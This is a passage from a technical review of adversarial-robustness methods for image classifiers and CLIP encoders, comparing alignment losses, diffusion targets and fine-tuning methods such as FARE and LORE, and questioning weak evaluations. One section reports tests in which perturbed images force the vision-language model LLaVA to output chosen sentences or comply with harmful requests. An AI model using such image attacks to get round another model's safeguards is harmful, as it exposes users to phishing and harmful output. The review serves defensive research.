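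Kannan and colleagues also proposed two variants that take little compute because they need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two random clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, the network with logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under PGD with default settings, but 5.0% with larger steps and 10,000 restarts. Its accuracy was still 54.1% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so withstanding a gradient-free attack does not prove robustness either.

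### Predicting rotations

An auxiliary task avoids comparing the two images directly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, rotated each attacked image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and trained the network to tell which rotation it had received. A small extra output layer $g$ reads the penultimate features and predicts the rotation. With $R_r$ for rotation by $r$, the loss is

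$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(x')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r}\mathrm{CE}\big(r,\, g(R_r(x'))\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The reasoning is that texture may be enough to recognise a zebra but not to tell whether it is upside down, which takes some knowledge of its shape. The attacked image's features must therefore keep information about shape.

Adding rotation prediction to plain adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Running 100 attack steps instead of 20 did not change the result. But when Hendrycks and colleagues added rotation prediction to TRADES, the gain was only 1.22 points, so most of the benefit disappears with a better baseline. Their figures imply that TRADES alone beat plain adversarial training by about 6.6 points, more than rotation prediction did.

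These results predate AutoAttack. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, which had failed to detect it in logit squeezing. A similar failure is less likely here because the method still relies mainly on adversarial training with labels, but the 5.6-point gain needs a stronger test.

Studies also disagree somewhat about which losses the attack used in training should maximise. Hendrycks and colleagues found that including the rotation loss was optional. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) reports that attacks built from both the label loss and the self-supervised loss gave the most robust models.

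### Attacked images as positive pairs

Contrastive learning can train a network without labels. SimCLR, the usual starting point, treats two randomly cropped and recoloured views of an image as a positive pair and views of other images as negatives. Its features are accurate on clean images but not robust. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) reports that a linear classifier trained on them reached 91.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.63% under PGD.

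Their method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), makes the attacked image another positive. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the projected features of the two views, and $z_1'$ those of the first view after an attack. For a feature vector $z$ with a set of positives $P$, the contrastive loss becomes

$$\ell(z; P) = -\log \frac{\sum_{p\in P} e^{s(z,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in P} e^{s(z,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s(z,n)/\tau}}$$

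where $s$ is again cosine similarity and $n$ runs over the negatives. RoCL minimises

$$\ell\big(z_1; \{z_2, z_1'\}\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(z_1'; \{z_2\}\big)$$

The attack needs no label because it maximises $\ell(z_1'; \{z_2\})$. It searches for a change that makes the network confuse the image with a different one.

Most of the penalty for a successful attack comes from the second term. Suppose $\tau = 0.5$, the clean views have a similarity of 0.9, and there is one negative, with similarity 0 to everything. If the attack pushes $z_1'$ to a similarity of −0.5 with both clean views, the first term is 0.14. If the attack fails and the similarity stays at 0.9, the first term is 0.08. The difference is small because the clean view alone keeps the sum over positives large. Before weighting by $\lambda$, the second term is 1.31 if the attack succeeds and 0.15 if it fails.

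With a ResNet-18 and a linear classifier on its frozen features, RoCL had 40.27% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 44.50% for adversarial training with labels. RoCL's clean accuracy was two points higher, at 83.71%. When Kim and colleagues raised the number of attack steps to 100, RoCL still scored 39.74%.

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoCL's accuracy was 39.54% under PGD but only 23.38% under AutoAttack. Running PGD for more steps had not revealed this weakness.

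Self-supervised alignment is difficult partly because training and testing use different attacks. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) points out that robustness to attacks on the contrastive loss may not carry over to a later classification task. An attack that makes one cat look like another raises the contrastive loss but does not harm a classifier. At test time, an attacker looks for a change that makes the classifier label the cat a dog, and training may never have covered that change.

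Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), from the same year, uses two streams. One applies the ordinary contrastive loss to two clean views. The other attacks both views to push their features apart, then trains the network to match the attacked versions. ACL's accuracy drops by less than four points between PGD and AutoAttack, so its robustness is more credible than RoCL's. ACL is also useful as pretraining before training with labels. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports that a WideResNet-34-10 pretrained with ACL and then trained with TRADES gained 0.79 points of clean accuracy and 1.26 points of robust accuracy.

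### Why joint training is slow and hard to tune

Self-supervised learning takes many more passes over the data than learning with labels, and generating attacks makes every pass slower. Joint training does both, so the slowdowns multiply. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, self-supervised learning takes 10 times as many passes and attacks make each pass 7 times as slow, so training takes 70 times as long as ordinary training with labels. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) also identifies generating attacks during pretraining as the main computational burden.

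Self-supervised learning also needs strong augmentation, with heavy cropping and colour changes, and little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), whereas adversarial training works best with weak augmentation and about 50 times as much weight decay. A joint method has to compromise. DynACL, for example, changes the strength of the augmentation during training.

The loss itself can create another conflict. Once an attack succeeds, the attacked image's features resemble those of some other image. A symmetric loss moves the features of both images in a positive pair, so it also pulls the clean features towards that other image. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) argues that this makes the contrastive and adversarial goals conflict, and treats attacked images differently from ordinary positives. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023)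 calls the problem identity confusion and adds a loss that pushes clean images away from negative examples.

### Decoupled adversarial contrastive learning

Zhang and colleagues avoid these conflicts by solving the two problems one after the other. Their method, DeACL, has two stages:

1. Train a teacher $f_1$ with SimCLR on clean images for 1,000 passes, without any attacks, and freeze it.
2. Train a student $f_2$ on attacked images, with the teacher's feature vector for each clean image as the target in place of a label.

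With $d$ for the cosine loss, the student minimises

$$d\big(f_2(x),\, f_1(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_2(x'),\, f_2(x)\big)$$

where $\lambda = 2$ and the attack finds $x'$ by maximising $d(f_2(x'), f_1(x))$ in five PGD steps. This is TRADES with feature vectors in place of labels and probabilities. One term pulls the student's clean features towards the teacher's, and the other pulls its attacked features towards its own clean ones. Pulling the attacked features straight towards the teacher's worked less well.

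The teacher has almost no robustness, but this does little harm because it only processes clean images. The student therefore has to get its robustness from the attacks in the second stage. Because the teacher is fixed, its targets also prevent collapse. When Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive loss as further protection against collapse, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 34.18%.

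They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a linear classifier on the frozen features. The top row is a network trained in the ordinary adversarial way:

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 79.86% | 49.89% | 46.19% | – |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 23.38% | 3.18 |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 2.65 |
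| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 12.60 |
| DeACL | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% | 0.45 |

(AdvCL is a relative of RoCL that adds a view containing only fine detail and a second encoder pretrained on ImageNet.)

DeACL is the most robust of the methods that don't use labels and almost six times as fast as the next fastest. It is fast because the amounts of computation in its two stages add up instead of multiplying, giving a factor of 17 rather than 70. However, PGD overstates DeACL's robustness too. DeACL is four points ahead of adversarial training with labels under PGD but almost a point behind under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, DeACL scored 20.34% under AutoAttack and adversarial training with labels scored 21.61%.

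Separating the stages also helps show which settings matter. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 6.93% with strong augmentation in the second stage, which RoCL and ACL use throughout, and to 34.77% with their very small weight decay. These settings may therefore explain much of the weakness of joint training, although Zhang and colleagues did not rerun RoCL or ACL with better ones.

The choice of teacher has a smaller effect. Under AutoAttack, the student reached 46.29% accuracy with a teacher trained by MoCo v2, another contrastive method, and 41.31% with one trained by Barlow Twins, which uses no negatives. A VICReg teacher produced the student with the highest clean accuracy, 82.10%, but that student reached only 43.65% under AutoAttack.

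DeACL can also pretrain a network for adversarial training with labels. After this fine-tuning, the network reached 83.95% clean accuracy and 50.39% under AutoAttack, 4.1 and 4.2 points above adversarial training from scratch. That baseline is weak, since a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES usually scores a little over 49% under AutoAttack. The gain in robustness over a good baseline is probably closer to one point, though the gain in clean accuracy looks larger.

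### ProFeAT and the projection head

In DeACL, the student's own features have to match the teacher's. ProFeAT, a 2024 method with the same two stages, loosens this constraint by adding a projection head to the student. The teacher learned its features without attacks, and some of what they encode is fragile, so a student that copies them exactly has trouble becoming robust.

Before ProFeAT, Zhang and colleagues tried a projection head in DeACL's second stage, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 42.48%. The results may differ because ProFeAT applies its losses to both the features and the head's output. A loss on the output alone does not penalize changes in the features that the projection removes.

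### Activations and gradients: two unsettled claims

Two recent methods report much larger gains, but neither compares the features of a clean image directly with those of its attacked version.

Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *FGAA* that attacked images activate different channels from clean ones. They measure this with an overlap ratio, the number of channels active for both images divided by the number active for either. Their remedy, fine-grained activation alignment, inserts modules into the last block of the network. Each module has a linear layer that predicts the class from the feature map. The module then multiplies each feature by that layer's weight for the true class in training, or for the predicted class at test time. The added loss is the cross-entropy of the module's prediction.

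On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 scored 62.18% under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.50% for plain adversarial training. Several other results suggest that the attacks were not working properly, because a working attack cannot make a network more accurate than it is on clean images. The network's clean accuracy was 86.19%, but it scored 86.62% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 92.34% when PGD targeted only the final output.

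Kuang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack in which PGD targeted the first inserted module. Accuracy dropped to 40.92% with 20 steps and 38.48% with 100. Plain adversarial training scored 45.50% and 42.75% under the corresponding standard attacks, so the method's worst results are below the baseline's. Under AutoAttack, they report 62.68% for their method and 56.20% for plain adversarial training. However, other papers measure 46% to 48% for the plain adversarially trained network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack should not be ten points higher than under PGD. The claimed gain is therefore not credible without a new test.

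Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, train only on clean images and align gradients with features. For each chosen layer with features $F_i$, the added loss is

$$1 - \cos\big(F_i,\, \nabla_{F_i}\mathcal{L}\big)$$

A small change $\delta$ to the input $x$ alters the loss by about $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\cdot\delta$. If the gradient is parallel to $x$, a change perpendicular to $x$ leaves the loss the same to first order.

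But the attacker can also move parallel to $x$. For example, if $x = (3, 4)$, a gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ is parallel to it and has length 1. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, moving along this gradient raises the loss by 0.5, as it would for any other gradient of length 1. Aligning the gradient with $x$ therefore changes the direction of the worst attack but does not by itself weaken it. Lin and colleagues assume that changes along $x$ are mostly harmless, which would need separate evidence.

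Their CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| AutoPGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted AutoPGD | 0.0% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

Adversarial training does better under AutoPGD than under PGD, so the attacks probably had different settings, and only comparisons within a row are safe. DeepDefense is far ahead of adversarial training under PGD but well behind it under targeted AutoPGD. The bottom row can't be right, because AutoAttack includes a targeted AutoPGD attack, and that attack alone reduced the undefended network to zero. DeepDefense's lead under Square Attack suggests its effect may not be pure gradient masking. Still, one attack reduces its accuracy to 19.35%, so DeepDefense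 is not more robust than adversarial training.

### Consistent predictions

Consistency regularisation has smaller gains and better tests. Cons-AT, an earlier method, makes two augmented versions of an image, attacks both and penalises any difference between the two predictions. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, extend this from the two attacked images to the mixtures between them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the augmented versions, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ their attacked forms, and $\rho$ a mixing proportion. Domain-interpolation consistency adds the loss

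$$\ell\Big(f\big(\rho x_1' + (1-\rho)x_2'\big),\;\; \rho f(x_1) + (1-\rho) f(x_2)\Big)$$

For example, if the network gives the two clean versions probabilities of 90% and 60% for cat, an equal mixture of the attacked versions should get 75%. The full method, RAAT, also uses a weaker attack on training images close to the decision boundary.

| ResNet-18, averages of three runs | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
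|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

Both consistency methods improve on adversarial training in all four columns. RAAT's lead over Cons-AT is within the variation between runs, so its more elaborate loss has no clear advantage here. Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method that averages the network's weights during training. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.72% to 51.65%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76%. Neither consistency method adds a component to the finished network, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test without a special adaptive attack.

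### Invariance is not correctness

A network can give the same wrong answer for a clean image and its attacked version. Alignment alone cannot correct this mistake, and it can make classes harder to tell apart, because the easiest way to stop features from changing under attack is to make them respond less to everything, including the differences between classes.

Clean logit pairing is an extreme case, since it pulls together the logits of random images that usually belong to different classes. In Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it cut clean accuracy from 83.0% to 73.9%, and their strongest attack still reduced robust accuracy to 0.0%. Giving the added loss more weight can also lower clean accuracy. In fine-grained activation alignment, accuracy fell from 86.19% to 84.50% when the weight was raised from 2 to 10, and to 9.99%, the level of guessing, at a weight of 20. Kuang and colleagues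 attribute this to the added loss outweighing the main classification loss.

At moderate weights, and with labels or distinct targets in the loss, the damage is usually small or absent. The comparisons below are all with adversarial training:

| Method | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, Tiny ImageNet | −4.2 | +0.2 | PGD, 100 restarts |
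| Rotation prediction, CIFAR-10 | −0.7 | +5.6 | PGD |
| DeACL, frozen features, CIFAR-10 | +0.3 | −0.9 | AutoAttack |
| DeACL, fine-tuned with labels, CIFAR-10 | +4.1 | +4.2 | AutoAttack |
| Cons-AT, CIFAR-10 | +0.5 | +1.0 | AutoAttack |
| RAAT, CIFAR-10 | +0.8 | +1.2 | AutoAttack |

The objection is strongest against logit pairing, which forces the outputs together without adding information about what the image contains. DeACL's distinct targets guard against this, but its clean accuracy is about 11 points below what Kim and colleagues measured for SimCLR. Adversarial training with labels lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 10.6 points, in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, so self-alignment does not seem to add much to the usual loss of accuracy from making a network robust.

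Wang and colleagues tested more directly where enforcing invariance helps. They selected the training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the strength of the attack on these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly changed the network's final robustness. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. This fits Lee and Chung's finding that shuffling the labels of robustly unlearnable images did not reduce robust test accuracy. Enforcing invariance on the most fragile images seems to reduce clean accuracy and add little robustness.

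They conclude that the prediction should stay the same under attack but the features need not. In their ideal, the features change in proportion to the perturbation, so half the perturbation produces half the change at every layer. Constant features also satisfy this condition, so training also needs a label loss.

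## Frozen pretrained models as targets: diffusion models, self-supervised models and CLIP

A student network can learn to match its features for attacked images to a frozen pretrained model's features for the clean versions, instead of to its own clean features. The pretrained features often contain more information about images than the student could learn from its own training set. Most pretrained models, like the teacher in DeACL, are not robust themselves, so the student still has to train on attacked images.

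Researchers have used several kinds of frozen models as targets, including diffusion models, self-supervised models and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The results conflict. Diffusion features improve adversarial training fairly reliably, but self-supervised and CLIP features made it fail outright in a study that tested all three. Other studies trained robust networks with CLIP's features as the only target.

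### Reading features from a denoising network

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Its training data are ordinary images with random noise added, and it learns to recover the originals. The strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers already use diffusion models as a source of synthetic training images. Huang and colleagues also use the features inside the denoising network. Their method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), handles each training image in four steps:

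1. Add a small, fixed amount of noise to the clean image, and run the frozen diffusion model on it together with the class label.
2. Read the activations near the middle of the network and average each channel over all positions. The resulting vector is the target $t$.
3. Attack the image against the current classifier, as in ordinary adversarial training.
4. Pass the classifier's features for the attacked image through a projection head, a three-layer network that trains along with the classifier, and compare the output with $t$.

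The classifier then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(P(h(x')),\, t\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.2$$

Huang and colleagues chose a noise level of 1.2 in a search on CIFAR-100 and used it everywhere else. The noise level has little effect on robust accuracy, which stayed between 63.91% and 64.30% on CIFAR-10 over a tenfold range of levels, compared with 63.35% without alignment. The CIFAR-10 diffusion model is the same one that generated the synthetic images, so the method needs no extra data or pretraining there. Training takes 4% longer on CIFAR and 13% longer on ImageNet.

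The table shows each result without and with alignment. All the networks were trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet.

| Network and synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, none | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% | 62.28% → 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% | 66.70% → 69.19% |
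| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% | 70.25% → 71.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% | 72.00% → 73.68% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, none | 71.91% → 74.53% | 49.40% → 51.77% | 40.01% → 44.65% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, with synthetic | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% | 43.54% → 47.64% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, with synthetic | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% | 50.75% → 55.81% |

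Every entry improves, including clean accuracy, which most robustness methods lower. On CIFAR-10, the gain under ℓ∞ attacks is 2.4 points without synthetic images and well under one point with them, apparently because the images transfer some of the same knowledge from the diffusion model to the classifier. The smaller gain still exceeds the spread between runs, which was at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

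With a million synthetic images, doubling the training time without alignment gives an ℓ∞ result of 63.96%, almost the same as DRA's. A modified KL loss called IKL comes within 0.1 points of DRA at 20 million images. Neither matches DRA on ℓ2 attacks, where longer training adds nothing and IKL is 2.2 points behind.

The ImageNet networks in the table started from the weights of DINOv3, a large self-supervised vision model. Alignment helped more in training from scratch, where it raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.06% to 50.24%.

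### Why diffusion features help

Frozen diffusion features seem to be only slightly robust on their own. Mika Yagoda and colleagues reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small classifier on top of such features, but that classifier adds random noise to every test image. When Huang and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over the noise, accuracy fell to 17.3%. They then fixed the noise and tested a linear classifier on the frozen features. It resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was far less robust than an adversarially trained one at the usual perturbation size.

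Diffusion features are also diverse. A standard measure of this is uniformity, which is how evenly the features of different images spread over a sphere after each vector is scaled to length one. Adversarial training brings clean and attacked features closer together but makes the features less uniform, so the network keeps less information about each image. Diffusion features are more uniform than those of an ordinary classifier and also change less under attack. Networks trained with DRA improve the trade-off between uniformity and stability under attack.

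The frequency content of attacks is a third clue. High frequencies in an image are changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are gradual changes across larger areas. Attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have much of their energy in high frequencies, while attacks on the diffusion features concentrate on low ones, as do attacks on robust networks. This result was not guaranteed, because earlier work had found that masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image, depend on higher frequencies and make poor starting points for adversarial training.

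Huang and colleagues also counted how many directions in feature space the classifier uses. They kept only the directions along which the features vary most and recorded how many preserve 99% of clean accuracy, and how many give the highest robust accuracy:

| Training of a WideResNet-28-10 | Directions for 99% of clean accuracy | Directions at peak robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
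| With DRA | 42 | 22 |
| With synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

As directions are added, robust accuracy first rises and then falls, so attacks probably work mainly through the minor directions. DRA moves the peak from 9 directions to 22, which suggests that more of the feature space holds information that survives an attack. But synthetic images raise robustness more than DRA does while slightly lowering the first count. Using more directions is therefore one way to make a network robust, but it is not necessary.

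A control experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to explaining why alignment works. They trained the same encoder architecture on the same noisy images, but to classify them instead of denoising them. The resulting network was about as accurate as a linear classifier on the diffusion features, but using it as an alignment target lowered the student's robust accuracy from 64.09% to 62.62%, which is worse than no alignment. The student also became more sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

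Learning to reconstruct the image therefore seems to matter, since neither noise in the input nor a target that separates the classes well is enough. This may be because a classifier can discard any information that doesn't help tell the classes apart. The training data matter less. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator that Huang and colleagues did not adapt to CIFAR-10, still raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and ℓ2 robustness by 2.0 points, but raised ℓ∞ robustness by only 0.25 points.

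The diffusion network's architecture does not explain the gain either. Adversarially fine-tuning the diffusion encoder itself, without synthetic data, gave 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy, both lower than the results for the WideResNet trained to match its features.

### The collapse with self-supervised targets

Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion target in their ImageNet set-up with features from DINOv3, MAE or CLIP and left everything else unchanged. Every run collapsed within a few epochs, and the adversarial training loss did not fall. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 did not help.

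"Collapse" here means that training failed. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the features became constant, which is the usual meaning of collapse in self-supervised learning. They suggest that the self-supervised objectives conflict with adversarial training because, without denoising, the models never learned features that stay stable and informative when the input changes.

In the same experiments, the student benefits from starting with DINOv3's weights but apparently cannot train towards its features. If students could not train towards self-supervised and CLIP features in general, most work on making CLIP robust would be impossible.

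### TeCoA: robust CLIP through class names

CLIP consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$ that output vectors in the same space. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's:

$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big)$$

CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, meaning that it needs no training on the classes in question. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, receive the image only through CLIP's image encoder, so an attack on CLIP is also an attack on them. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced the original encoder's average accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%.

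TeCoA, the first method for making the encoder robust, is plain adversarial training with the similarities $f_k$ as logits. It fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarial ImageNet images and freezes the text encoder, so the targets are the text vectors of ImageNet's 1,000 class names.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with this. The loss uses only those 1,000 prompts, so it doesn't prevent fine-tuning from distorting the encoder's features for images of anything else. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the length of the features, so fine-tuning can change that length arbitrarily, which harms a language model that takes the raw features as input.

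### FARE: the original encoder as its own target

Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, removes the text altogether. With $\phi_0$ for the original frozen encoder, it minimises

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x') - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The student starts as a copy of the target. The attack moves the student's features as far as possible from the original clean ones, and the update moves them back toward the clean ones. The method uses no projection head or labels, and the Euclidean distance controls the length of the features as well as their direction. Two passes over ImageNet are enough, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

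If the loss is small, the clean features barely change, so the new encoder can replace the old one inside a vision-language model without retraining the rest. A theorem gives the corresponding guarantee for zero-shot classification. For any text vector $\psi$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi) - \cos(\phi_0(x),\psi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|,\,\|\phi_0(x)\|\big)}$$

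Suppose the longer of the two vectors has length 10 and fine-tuning has moved the features by 0.5. Then no similarity can change by more than 0.1, and a class that leads by more than 0.2 must keep its lead. The inequality is true of any two vectors, so it also holds for attacked features. However, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, found that ImageNet images have an average similarity of only 0.285 with the prompt for their own class, so leads of 0.2 are probably rare.

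### What FARE gains in vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and averaged the model's scores on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The averages combine different metrics and are not percentages.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
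| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Both methods make a non-robust model partly robust. FARE's advantage is mostly on clean images, where it scores almost ten points higher than TeCoA. Under attack it leads by one to five points, except on one of the question-answering datasets at 4/255, where TeCoA is slightly ahead. With FARE, LLaVA names fewer objects that aren't in the picture than with TeCoA, but more than with the original encoder.

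Targeted attacks are a more practical danger, because someone could post an altered image that makes a model output a phishing link. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to output one of six sentences, using 25 images for each and 10,000 attack steps. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at a perturbation size of 2/255. With an encoder trained by either method at 4/255, none succeeded, even when the perturbation size was also 4/255. The attack is much less successful with only 500 steps.

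The robust encoders also make LLaVA less vulnerable to images designed to make it comply with harmful requests. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the original model complied with 24 of 40 requests, compared with 14 for TeCoA and 15 for FARE. The TeCoA and FARE counts are close to those on unaltered images. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary, and stronger attacks may succeed more often.

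### Zero-shot accuracy and a misleading average

Zero-shot classification gives FARE a less clear win. These results are for the two encoders trained at 4/255, under the first two attacks of AutoAttack:

| Encoder | ImageNet clean | ImageNet 4/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
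| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, TeCoA is 11 points more robust, as expected given that it trained on ImageNet's labels. FARE has the higher average on the other datasets, but its half-point lead at 4/255 comes mostly from PCAM, a set of tissue images with only two classes. FARE scores 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% at both budgets, which is what a network would score if it gave nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. FARE still leads at 2/255 when PCAM is excluded.

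When both methods train at 2/255, FARE is 6.5 points less robust than TeCoA to attacks at 4/255. Copying the original features therefore reliably improves clean accuracy on new tasks, but whether it improves robustness depends on the perturbation budget and the task.

### LORE: a limit on how far clean features may move

FARE's loss has no term for the clean image, so it preserves the clean features only indirectly, by pulling the features of attacked images toward them. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) found that this works badly at the start of training. Clean accuracy drops sharply, especially at larger perturbation budgets, and does not fully recover.

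The simplest remedy is a second term, $\lambda\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|^2$, but in their tests it bought clean accuracy at a high price in robustness. LORE instead minimises FARE's loss subject to a limit for every image:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|^2$$

To enforce the limit, LORE gives each image its own weight on the clean term, which a small network computes from the image's original features. Training alternates between this network and the main one, raising the weight for images over their limit and lowering it for images under it. The clean term therefore acts mainly on images that would otherwise exceed their limit.

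| Encoder and training budget | Clean, FARE → LORE | At 4/255, FARE → LORE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 4/255, 13 zero-shot datasets | 44.7% → 50.2% | 18.2% → 22.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14, 4/255, ImageNet | 69.2% → 77.3% | 30.7% → 30.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, 4/255, ImageNet | 78.3% → 80.2% | 44.0% → 49.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, 8/255, ImageNet | 69.4% → 80.5% | 44.1% → 48.5% |

(One table in the appendix gives the dataset for the DINOv2 runs as a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while the rest of the paper says full ImageNet.)

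LORE improves clean accuracy in every row and robustness in three of four. Khodabandeh and colleagues show that the limit keeps every cosine similarity within $2\sqrt\rho$ of its original value. This theory adds little, because at $\rho = 0.1$, their usual setting, the bound is 0.63, more than twice the typical similarity between an image and its own class. LORE also updates the encoder five times for each batch of attacks, so if the FARE runs made only one update, part of the gain may come from more training.

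### Bringing text back

FARE avoids overfitting to class names by using no text. Waseda and colleagues argue that training should use text because attackers do, and that TeCoA's only problem is the poor quality of its texts. Their method, QT-AFT, adds to FARE's loss a contrastive loss between each attacked image and a caption of about 50 words, generated in advance by a vision-language model. The attack maximises both losses. Training uses ImageNet, and the scores are averages over 16 other datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255.

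| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet robust | Zero-shot clean | Zero-shot robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.8% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 20.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE with class labels | 26.9% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE with captions (QT-AFT) | 19.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Labels mostly help on ImageNet itself, while captions help on the other datasets. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered the zero-shot robust average to 24.3%, and removing nouns lowered it to 23.2%. However, removing nouns raised accuracy on a dataset of textures, whose class names are words such as "striped", from 14.6% to 20.8%.

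With the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averages 24.7% to FARE's 25.5%, but PCAM distorts this average as well. On PCAM, FARE scores 48.0% with or without an attack, whereas QT-AFT scores 60.7% on clean images and 28.4% under attack. On the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT leads by 0.8 points.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, drop ImageNet and return to the kind of data that CLIP came from. Their method, AdvFLYP, attacks a million images from the web and matches each with its original caption. Two optional terms keep the attacked image's predictions or features close to the student's own for the clean image and to the original CLIP's for the same attacked image. Here are the averages over 14 datasets, with AutoAttack at 1/255:

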